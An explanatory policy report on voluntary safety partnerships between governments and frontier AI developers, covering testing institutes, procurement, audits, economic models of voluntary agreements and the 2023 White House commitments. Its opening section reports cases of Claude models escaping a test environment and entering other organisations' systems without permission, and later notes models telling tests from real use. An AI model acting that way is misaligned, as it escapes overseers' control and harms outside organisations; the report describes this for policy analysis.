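# Governments' roles in voluntary frontier AI safety partnerships with developers

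## Voluntary safety commitments and what governments can do about them

In a voluntary frontier AI safety partnership, a company that builds some of the world's most capable AI models agrees with a government to test those models, secure them or sometimes hold them back, although no law requires it to. The practice dates from July 2023, when the Biden administration obtained promises from seven American AI companies. British, South Korean and European Union officials have since sponsored their own versions, and the Trump administration, which at first played down the dangers, took up the idea again in 2026. Some companies have only signed a page of principles, while others let government scientists test a model before its public release.

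The main dangers are that a model might help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon, find and exploit flaws in other people's software, or act outside its operator's control. The last has already happened. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* mentions four cases, all disclosed by Anthropic, in which the company's Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

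A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines the frontier relative to the current cutting edge, so a model can drop out of the category as newer ones surpass it. Between 2023 and 2026 the most important frontier developers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. The group is small because entry is expensive. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with advisers from more than 30 countries, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A government that wants to influence such models has perhaps half a dozen firms to talk to, which partly explains why talking has looked like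 a workable policy.

### A promise, a policy, a contract and a law

A voluntary safety commitment is a public promise about safety that a company is not legally required to make. On 29 September 2026, the heads of six companies signed an accord at the White House that committed each firm, among other things, to having an independent outsider assess its safety controls. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord contains no penalties, so a company that skipped the assessment would not be fined, though it would risk embarrassment and perhaps worse relations with the federal government.

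A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Many frameworks take an if-then form: if tests show that a model can give real help with a biological weapon, the company will not release it until certain safeguards are in place. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its plan for tracking and reducing catastrophic risks, is one example. The company writes and interprets its own framework, and can rewrite it. Narayanan and colleagues observe that some provisions of the wider approach to risk that OpenAI published in October 2023 no longer apply, and that the team it had made responsible for aligning AI systems with human intentions has disbanded. OpenAI needed no government's permission for either change. No one outside a company routinely checks the central judgement in its framework, how much risk is acceptable,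 and Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating that decision before a release.

Promises to governments and company frameworks often overlap. OpenAI published its 2023 approach because the British government had asked developers for voluntary commitments before a summit. A company can also promise a government that it will write a framework and follow it. The government then gains a public record of the promise but no control over the framework's contents.

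A contract term is legally binding, but only on the parties that signed it. If one side breaks it, the other can withhold payment, cancel or sue. Developers commonly license their models under acceptable use policies that forbid certain applications, which might include designing weapons. When the customer is a ministry, these usage restrictions bind the state. A government buyer can also write duties for the developer into the contract. The public may never see either kind of clause.

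A legal duty applies to every company within its scope, whether or not the company agreed to it. California's SB 53, a frontier AI law passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and lets the state's attorney general seek fines from those that do not. A framework that a developer first published voluntarily can therefore become compulsory. Laws of this kind remain rare. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025, and described risk management in the field as still largely voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to make parts of it a legal requirement.

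Official guidance is weaker than any of these because nobody has agreed to follow it. In October 2026, for example, three US agencies issued ten practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent breaks its operator's rules during training or testing. The recommended steps include notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

### The levers

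Two government bodies do most of the technical work in these partnerships. The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is the British government's laboratory for testing advanced models and studying their risks. It moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, under the reorganisation described in *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026).

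Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It opened under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. It was renamed again in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST's page under the newest name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives it the tasks of making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests of what their models can do in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

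A lever is a means by which a government influences a commitment. The three main ones are funding, procurement and audit.

A company's offer to let outsiders test its model is of little use if no outsider has the staff or computers to do it, so the government pays for scientists and computing time. The scientists build tests that the company lacks, and the company hands over a model because it wants the results, which arrive early enough to change the safeguards before release. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to publicly funded computing worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government added £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Public money can also go to researchers outside the institute, and in February 2026 AISI announced funding for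 60 projects on alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. CAISI has $10 million a year, which *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) puts at about an eighth of AISI's budget.

Developers sometimes provide resources to governments. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a trade association's summary of the British budget, mentions up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic for a national biosecurity programme. This may be a good deal for the government, but it also gives the government a reason to please two of the companies whose models it tests.

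Procurement is government purchasing, and an agency can set conditions and buy only from suppliers that accept them. It could require test results before purchase and prompt notice of accidents afterwards, and stop paying if the supplier broke the terms. A developer's willingness to accept such terms depends on how much it wants the sale, and a company with many private customers can refuse. Safety also competes with a buyer's other priorities. techUK, for example, wants British research contracts to reward firms for what they build, employ and invest in the country. A buyer may also want fewer safeguards, and a ministry can make the removal of a usage restriction a condition of the contract.

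In an audit, someone outside the company checks whether its safety claims are true and its safeguards work. (Bengio and colleagues also count a company's reviews of itself as audits.) If a developer says its model will not help anyone make a nerve agent, for example, the auditor gets access to the model, tries to obtain that help from it, and reports the results to the company, its board, a government or the public. If the model does help, someone then has to decide whether to fix the fault or delay the release.

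Government testing of frontier models can go wrong in the access developers give, the tests themselves and the disclosure of results. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which lets testers see what a model could do for someone who had bypassed its refusals. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. But the tests are fallible. Bengio and colleagues warn that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that finding no danger is weak evidence that there is none. In August 2026 the White House chose to keep its framework for vetting new models private (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*), so outsiders who hear that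 a model has passed cannot tell what tests it passed.

Governments can also call companies together in public and ask them to agree to something, which costs the state almost nothing and is cheaper than any of these measures. Before its 2023 summit, the British government proposed five principles, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic endorsed. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that the 2026 accord came out of a White House lunch with nearly two dozen technology executives. Public meetings like these make refusal conspicuous, and no chief executive wants to be the only one who didn't sign. But the agreements may require almost nothing of the companies unless somebody later checks whether they complied.

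Any tool a government uses to strengthen a safeguard can also weaken it. A government can underfund its own testers, hold a signing ceremony to delay a law, or obstruct another country's audit. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* refers to reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had finished reviewing them. AISI said in September 2026 that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, though he did not name them all. If the reports are right, British testers lost time with some models even though no company had withdrawn a promise.

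### Why both sides prefer a promise

Governments usually argue for voluntary commitments on the grounds of speed. Narayanan and colleagues point out that new AI capabilities reach the public faster than policymakers can react, and a president can sign an accord in an afternoon. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed. A voluntary deal is easy to revise as evidence comes in, but the company can revise it just as easily as the government can.

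Governments also lack expertise. The company that trained a new model holds most of the knowledge about it and has commercial reasons not to share it, so a voluntary partnership may be the quickest way for governments to get access. Even with that access, small public bodies struggle to keep up. CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, the replacement resigned after a few months, and in November ABC News reported that the centre still had no permanent head.

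Some governments do not want to legislate. The Trump administration has held that AI companies should police themselves, and the tasks that NIST lists for its centre include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". In Britain, the difficulty is that Parliament has limited power over most of the leading developers because they are American. "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed," Narayan said of the access his testers had secured.

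One benefit of these partnerships for companies is access to government expertise. Developers can hire biologists and hackers, but they cannot easily find out what intelligence agencies know about real weapons programmes. The May 2026 testing agreements allow for work in classified settings, and specialists from across the US government take part and give feedback. This may be why OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

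Reputation matters as well. Eastland cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who back stricter limits on AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who wrote after signing the accord that it should give people "more confidence" in what the laboratories build. A company may also hope for sales, since a cautious agency will find it easier to buy a model that government scientists have already examined.

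Companies may also sign voluntary commitments in the hope of avoiding a law, or at least getting a milder one. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies to show the government their models before release. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days for the review and the final version allowed 30, a change that Politico, quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), considered a victory for the industry. But some companies may sign to influence what a law says rather than to prevent it. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman have both pushed for government guardrails, and the accord itself leaves open the possibility that its steps will one day become law. The strength of either motive depends on whether companies believe a law is coming, a question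 that theories of networks and hierarchies can help answer.

### Timeline, July 2023 to December 2026

The early promises spread quickly. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* reported that a second group of companies, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, signed in September 2023. With *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST opened a consultation that runs into February 2027. "Uplift" is the extra ability that a model gives its user.

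| Date | Event | Main lever |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies make safety promises to the White House; eight more follow in September | Convening |
| November 2023 | Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park | Convening |
| May 2024 | Companies at the Seoul summit promise to publish safety frameworks | Convening |
| August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic agree to testing by the US AI Safety Institute | Audit |
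| July 2025 | The European Union publishes a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may choose to sign | Convening, with a law behind it |
| Early 2026 | The Pentagon and Anthropic fall out over usage restrictions | Procurement |
| May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI sign testing agreements with CAISI | Audit |
| June 2026 | A US executive order asks developers for early access to their models | Audit |
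| September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House accord | Convening and audit |
| October 2026 | Britain announces another £120 million for AISI | Funding |
| November–December 2026 | NIST takes comments on its draft guidance about uplift | Audit |

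## How to tell a network from a hierarchy, and why firms sign

Organisation theorists distinguish three ways of getting people with different interests to act together. In a market they trade at a price, and in a hierarchy somebody with authority gives instructions and can punish refusal. Walter Powell's *Neither Market nor Hierarchy* (1990) used examples from craft trades, high-technology industries and regional economies to describe the third, the network, in which separate organisations keep communicating and exchanging things over time and each expects the others to reciprocate. A government can get a frontier model tested in any of these ways. It can pay the developer for access, order it to hand the model over, or offer its own scientists' findings in return for early access.

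Networks may be especially good at gathering and processing information, a point David Ronfeldt takes from Powell's text in a comment on P2P Foundation's *Forms of Economic Organization*. Governments need developers' knowledge, so this is one reason to expect them to bargain with developers rather than command them.

In network governance, organisations that depend on one another bargain over what to do, and each can refuse. In a hierarchy, an authority can decide for the others and penalise refusal. A developer that leaves a network loses whatever the other members were giving it, while one that defies a hierarchy may face a fine.

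### Forms of network

*Modes of Network Governance* (Provan and Kenis, 2008) defines a network narrowly, as three or more legally autonomous organisations that work towards a collective goal as well as their own. Members follow the rules voluntarily and must manage "without benefit of hierarchy or ownership". By this definition, one company and one government agency are not a network, however well they cooperate. A group can still be a network if a government founded it or even required organisations to join.

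Provan and Kenis sort networks by who governs them. Under shared governance, the members make all the decisions together and have roughly equal power. In a lead-organisation network, one member coordinates the rest and takes the key decisions, as a hospital might among local health services. In the third form, the network is run by a separate body set up only for that purpose, called a network administrative organisation.

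The best form depends on trust, the number of members, agreement on goals and how much coordination the task needs. Shared governance suits groups of fewer than about six to eight members who widely trust one another and share the same goals. Frontier developers are few enough, but they are rivals, and Provan and Kenis note that competition can make organisations reluctant to share information even when their purposes are similar. A lead organisation can work with less trust because its network consists largely of separate two-way relationships. A government testing body that has its own agreement with each developer resembles a lead organisation. A network administrative organisation works better for many members and complicated joint tasks, but the members need enough trust and agreement to supervise it together.

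Provan and Kenis built these propositions from earlier research and their own observations, and did not test them in the article. *Modes of network governance revisited*, a review of 15 years of empirical papers that cite the article, concluded that researchers had adopted its vocabulary but the theory still needed development and testing.

Chris Ansell and Alison Gash describe a more demanding arrangement, collaborative governance, in *Collaborative Governance in Theory and Practice* (2008). A public agency convenes a formal forum in which people from outside the state share in making the decision, with the aim of reaching consensus. Asking companies only for comments would not qualify, nor would having executives sign a text that officials wrote without them.

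### The shadow of hierarchy

A state that bargains with a company usually keeps its other powers. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf used the phrase "shadow of hierarchy" for negotiations in which the parties know that the state could impose an outcome if they fail to agree. When a minister asks developers to allow pre-release testing, for example, they will probably concede more if they expect parliament to pass a testing law otherwise than if they think parliament is deadlocked. The effect depends on what the companies expect, so a threat can work before anyone has drafted a bill, and may fail even with a bill in parliament if nobody expects it to pass.

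Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert applied the idea to European industry in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (2008), which examines companies' environmental self-regulation where the alternative was European legislation. Companies may fear a different authority from the one they are negotiating with. For example, an American developer negotiating with a federal agency may worry more about California or the European Union.

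### Six tests

These ideas suggest six questions to ask of any partnership between a government and a developer.

| Question | Answer typical of a network | Answer typical of a hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the arrangement? | Any member, which may be a government | The authority |
| Who sets its terms? | The members, by bargaining | The authority, perhaps after consultation |
| What does refusal cost? | The benefits of taking part | A fine, a ban or another punishment |
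| Who can impose a penalty? | Nobody, beyond criticism or exclusion | The authority |
| Does each side need the other? | Yes, so each has something to withhold | The authority can act without consent |
| Can outsiders see the terms? | Only if the members publish them | Usually, since most laws are public |

The answers will sometimes conflict. The consequences of refusal and the government's power to penalise deserve the most weight, because they determine whether a company is free to refuse. Who starts the arrangement is weak evidence, because governments often set up networks. Mutual need is a matter of degree. If a developer depends heavily on one government customer that has other suppliers, an offer of a contract on new terms may work much like an order.

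Whether outsiders can see the terms is poor evidence of whether an arrangement is a network or a hierarchy, since either can keep its terms secret. But without the terms, outsiders can hardly answer the other five questions. They also cannot criticise a company for breaking a promise they have never read, so a network loses one of its few sanctions.

### Why a firm signs

Economists have worked out the logic of the shadow most fully for pollution. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a regulator that offers a polluting firm a voluntary standard, with legislation as the alternative. The firm accepts if the standard costs it no more than the expected cost of the law it averts, meaning the cost of obeying the law multiplied by the chance that the law would pass. For a firm that has done nothing in advance, the condition that Fleckinger and Glachant (2010),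 in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, set out comes to:

C(a) ≤ p × C(L)

Here *a* is the effort the firm promises, *L* is the effort the law would require, *C* is the cost of a given effort, and *p* is the chance that the law passes.

Suppose effort *a* costs *a*² million dollars, so each additional unit costs more than the last. The law has a 0.25 chance of passing and would require effort 10, which costs $100 million. Refusing the deal therefore has an expected cost of $25 million. Effort 5 also costs $25 million, so the firm will sign for effort up to 5. It would turn down effort 6, which costs $36 million.

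The firm will promise up to half of what the law would demand, even though the law has only one chance in four of passing. Because the last units of effort are the most expensive, the firm prefers a certain, moderate burden to a gamble on a heavy one. A government that cared only about the average amount of effort would expect 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 from trying to legislate, so any deal between 2.5 and 5 would suit both sides better. Their bargaining skill would decide where in that range they settled. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) found that a mutually beneficial agreement always exists when there is a single firm, and that a greater chance of legislation generally raises the effort in it. In the example, a chance of 0.04 would reduce the most the firm will accept to 2, while a chance of 0.5 would increase it to about 7.

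Procurement can have the same effect as a stronger threat. If the government offers signatories a contract worth $24 million in profit, refusal costs the firm 25 + 24 = $49 million, and it will sign an agreement that requires effort up to 7. Without the contract, the government would have to raise the chance of legislation to 0.49 to get the same effort. Early access to government scientists' findings could also have this effect, if the firm valued it and could not get it without signing.

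Segerson and Miceli treat the chance of a law as fixed. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the regulator can increase it by working to persuade the legislature. The firm can weaken the regulator's incentive to do so by cleaning up a little in advance, because a law would then achieve less.

Suppose the firm starts with effort 2 and the chance of legislation drops from 0.25 to 0.10. If it refuses a deal, it faces a 0.10 chance of paying $100 million and a 0.90 chance of paying only the $4 million that effort 2 costs. Its expected cost is $13.6 million, so the most effort it will agree to falls from 5 to about 3.7. Fleckinger and Glachant conclude that early self-regulation reduces social welfare when a voluntary agreement follows it, but increases welfare when the regulator can only legislate. The result depends on how the regulator influences the legislature. If the regulator can affect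 how strict the law is but not how likely it is to pass, self-regulation leaves welfare unchanged. The mechanism is still a reason for some caution about safety frameworks that developers publish before negotiations begin, because such a framework may make models safer and also help the developer get an easier deal.

### Signing is not delivering

A firm that finds it worthwhile to sign may later find it worthwhile to cheat. The delivery condition below is an illustration, not part of Segerson and Miceli's model. Suppose a discovered breach costs the firm $50 million in lost customers, lawsuits and political trouble, and cheating saves it the whole cost of its promised effort, *a*² million dollars. The firm will then keep its promise only if *a*² is no more than 50 times the chance of discovery.

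If the chance of discovery is 0.18, cheating has an expected cost of $9 million, which is enough to hold a firm to effort 3. But a firm that had promised effort 5 would save $25 million by breaking its word, far more than it would expect to lose. An auditor who raised the chance of discovery to 0.5 would raise the expected loss to $25 million, which is enough to make the original promise credible without changing the law or the size of the punishment.

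The firm that promised effort 7 to win a contract is harder to hold to its promise. That effort costs $49 million, so the chance of discovering a breach would have to be 0.98. If the government would also cancel the $24 million contract on discovering one, the firm would stand to lose $74 million, and a chance of about 0.66 would be enough. A government that awards contracts for signing but never checks compliance may get little of the effort it was promised.

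*Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) analyses agreements that are not legally binding. If a firm breaks its agreement, the regulator can respond only by seeking the law that the agreement had postponed. The firm complies only if its promised effort costs no more than the future law and the lobbying over it, with those later costs discounted. A firm that cares little about the future may therefore sign just to delay legislation, without intending to comply.

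Glachant finds that such an agreement never reaches the socially best outcome but is sometimes better than the law that lobbying would have produced. If the legislature is hard to lobby, for example, the agreement does better with a patient firm, which fears a strict law later, and worse with an impatient one.

### Where the assumptions fail for AI

In the worked example, both sides know what effort costs, what the law would require and how likely it is to pass. Regulators can measure a factory's effort in tonnes of pollution avoided, but there is no comparable unit for the safety of a frontier model. A developer can run twice as many tests and learn almost nothing new. The biggest burden on the developer may be lost time. A month's delay matters little if competitors wait too, but could be very damaging if they don't.

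The model also assumes that signing averts the law. A US president cannot promise that Congress, California and the European Union will all refrain from legislating. If signing only lowered the chance of the law from 0.25 to 0.15, the most effort the firm in the example would accept would fall from 5 to about 3.4, because it might still have to comply with the law.

Some developers say they want legislation, perhaps because it would also bind their competitors, so the prospect of a law puts little pressure on them. Not every government wants more safety effort, and when a ministry pays for fewer usage restrictions, the same incentives push developers toward less of it.

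The most serious failure is that a firm weighs its own losses rather than the public's. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars cannot lose more than that, however many people an accident kills. It could therefore take more risk than the public would choose, even if it were certain to be caught and given the harshest fine.

If voluntary promises prevent a law, every developer benefits, including those that promised nothing, so each has some reason to let the others make the promises. Segerson and Miceli found that this free-riding can make an agreement less likely. In *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, Dawson and Segerson (2000) studied an industry that has to meet a collective emissions target or face a tax, and found that a sub-group of firms still has an incentive to take part. That is mildly encouraging for frontier AI, where a refusal by one of half a dozen companies would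 be easy to notice, but the firms they studied were not racing to develop a technology first.

### A simulated race

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) simulated a race of this kind in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Pairs of companies develop AI in steps, 100 on average, and the first to finish wins a prize of 10,000 units. If they finish together, they share it. Taking precautions costs 1 unit per step. A company that skips them is 1.5 times as fast in the main runs, but risks a disaster in which it loses all its gains. The 100 simulated companies tend to copy whichever strategy has earned the most, and Han and colleagues calculated how common each strategy becomes in the long run.

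The results depend on the risk of disaster. Two reckless companies finish 1.5 times as fast as two careful ones, so when the prize far outweighs everything else, the pair does better by being reckless as long as 1.5 × (1 − risk) is greater than 1, which means a risk below about 0.33. Above about 0.78, caution spreads through the population without any rule. Between those two levels, companies face a dilemma because the pair would do better if both took precautions, but recklessness spreads because a reckless company beats a careful one to the prize.

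Han and colleagues then let companies make a pledge before the race. The pledge takes effect only if both agree. If a company pledges and cheats, either its rival or an outside institution can impose a sanction that slows it down. A company that openly refuses to pledge faces no sanction. In the version with punishment by rivals, the most successful strategy across much of the dilemma range is to pledge, keep the pledge, punish cheats and race recklessly against anyone who refuses. Refusing therefore brings no advantage over a company that uses this strategy. At low risk, open refusal becomes the most common strategy, and the race does not slow down.

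Punishing all recklessness, with no option to refuse, did worse. When punishment was effective and burdened the punisher little, it suppressed risk-taking that would have benefited the pair. When it was less efficient, much recklessness remained in the dilemma range. Pledges are also practical because a regulator can offer them without knowing how dangerous a technology is. Han and colleagues point out that the risk often becomes clear only after wide adoption, when it may be too late to regulate.

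The simulation by Han and colleagues can show whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions and how far it holds when they change. It cannot show how often real developers would cheat, because the payoffs are assumed rather than measured. Developers in the simulation choose whether to pledge but are punished for breaking a pledge, and cheating returned when punishment was inefficient. The results therefore support pledges backed by penalties, but give little support to pledges without them. The simulation also assumes that a disaster harms only the company that caused it. If bystanders' losses were counted, recklessness would be worth tolerating only at much lower risks, if at all.

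### Evidence from other industries

The best-known test of promises without penalties comes from the chemical industry. Public opinion of American chemical companies had collapsed in the 1980s, particularly after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its more than 100 management practices included continually reducing waste, but each firm could decide by how much. Companies assessed their own progress once a year, and no outsider had to verify the results. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel persistent offenders but had never done so for failing to meet the programme's requirements.

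King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with non-members between 1987 and 1996, using data on 3,606 facilities that belonged to about 1,500 firms. Membership in their data grew from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996. They took each facility's emissions of 246 chemicals from a federal register, weighted them by toxicity and compared the total with the amount expected from a facility of the same size in the same line of business.

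Firms that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join Responsible Care. This may be adverse selection, in which poor performers join to share a good name, although King and Lenox also note that such firms have the most to learn from a programme. They found no evidence that membership made firms improve faster. Membership was not random, so members may have differed from other firms in ways the data missed, and emissions were only part of what the codes covered. Still, the study is a reason not to judge a programme by how many firms sign. The whole industry was getting cleaner, so anyone who looked only at members might have credited the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

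King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which twice passed its own assessment of a member to the federal regulator. In one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Responsible Care later became stricter. By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King concluded that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

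In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied which American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 kept their promises to regulate themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, which fits the delivery condition, and when they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Threats may therefore be better at getting firms to sign than at improving their conduct, perhaps because firms that sign under pressure do the minimum. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their promises, and Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement.

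Both studies relied on outside measures of performance that frontier AI lacks. Chemical plants had to report their emissions by law, whether or not they had joined Responsible Care, and the Clean Air Act gave inspectors a standard for judging a facility. No public register records how dangerous each frontier model is, so a researcher repeating King and Lenox's comparison for AI developers would have to rely largely on what the companies and their testers chose to publish.

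## The White House commitments of 2023

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris called together the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to stress their responsibility for making AI safe. At the companies' request, the White House hosted a further meeting on cybersecurity. On 21 July the same four companies, along with Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection, made eight voluntary commitments. The White House fact sheet issued that day, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists 20 countries the administration had consulted. According to *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, American officials drew up the terms in consultation with technology executives, and the companies may already have been following most of them.

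Eight more companies signed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). The later signers were a mixed group. Nvidia mainly sells chips and Palantir sells data-analysis software, yet both made essentially the same promises as OpenAI.

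### What the companies promised

Four of the eight commitments deal with frontier safety. In the other four, companies promise to label AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what models can and cannot do, study risks to society such as discrimination, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. The full July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), mixes precise duties with phrases so vague that almost any conduct would satisfy them.

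| Commitment | What an outsider could check | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test models before release | Whether independent experts took part | How much testing is enough, and what to do about a bad result |
| Share information on risks | Whether the company joined a forum | Whether it told the forum anything |
| Protect model weights | Very little without access to the company | How strong the protection must be |
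| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Whether a reward scheme exists | Which flaws qualify |

The testing commitment covers red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. It lists dangers to look for, including help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and a model's ability to copy itself, so a reader of a company's test report can check whether it covers each one. But the companies promised only to give these dangers "significant attention". The commitment doesn't say what test result would require them to delay a release, so a company could find a dangerous capability and release the model anyway without breaking this promise.

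In CNAS (2023), Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, welcomed the commitments' emphasis on outside testers because nobody had a straightforward way to identify all of a model's dangerous capabilities. The law firm Slaughter and May was less impressed, pointing out in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* that the companies would have tested their models before release anyway, and that the commitments do not specify the tests or who should carry them out.

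The companies agreed to "work toward" sharing information and to set up or join a forum for developing common standards. The forum "can facilitate" exchanges about new dangers, but the commitments do not require a company that discovers one to tell the government.

The commitments are fairly concrete about protecting model weights, the numbers inside a model that determine its output. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the company's controls. Companies must give access only to employees whose jobs require it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and store unreleased weights in an "appropriately secure environment". An auditor inside the company could check the access list and the insider programme, but the White House did not appoint one.

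A bug bounty, which pays people who report flaws, can fulfil the promise to reward outsiders. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies, told the newsletter Transformer that even a bounty that excludes many problems with models "arguably complies". According to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, the schemes at Google, Microsoft and Meta left out jailbreaks, or ways to get round a model's refusals.

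It is also unclear which models the promises cover. The July commitments that mention particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which then included GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" means the day of each release, a company that always trails the leader never has to test its models under these commitments. If it means July 2023, the promises soon covered most large new models.

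The September 2023 version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* compared each new model with the signing company's own best model. This brought in companies behind the frontier, but left out smaller models that were weaker overall but unusually good at one dangerous task. The September version also added qualifications. Companies had to consider the listed dangers only where they were relevant to the model, and to test and share information in ways consistent with privacy law and their contracts.

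### An announced order in place of a lever

The White House attached no money or purchasing contract to the commitments, assigned no one to check them, and set no date for progress reports. Outsiders had to ask the companies about their progress. In December 2024, 17 months after the first signing, the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, emailed Amazon's press office to request a statement on the company's progress. The correspondence appears in Brennan Center for Justice (2025).

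The administration planned to regulate AI. Its July fact sheet announced that it was preparing an executive order and that Biden would seek legislation, and the accompanying text described the companies' promises as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. In September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a "bridge to government action".

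This was an unusual shadow of hierarchy. In Segerson and Miceli's model, a firm signs to avert a law, but the administration had said it would issue an order anyway. Signing might still have made a statute less likely, since Congress was slower and less certain to act. It may also have given the companies some influence over the order. The dangers that developers later had to report on, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication, closely match the list in the July commitments. The White House said in 2024 that the order had built on the commitments.

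### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Most of it instructed federal agencies, but section 4.2 imposed a duty on companies. That section relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, including the power to demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise".

Under the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), the Commerce Department had 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, potential "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. The companies had to report:

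- their training plans, and how they protected the training process
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-teaming, and what they had done in response

Until the department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. Running at its theoretical maximum, such a cluster would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days.

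The department sent a mandatory survey to developers on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed regular reporting in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register. Companies would notify the department every quarter of relevant work done or planned for the next six months, then answer any detailed questions within 30 days. A company that no longer met the criteria would have to keep filing until it had sent seven quarterly reports with nothing new. The law firm Hinckley Allen warned clients in *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI* that failure to comply could bring civil and criminal penalties.

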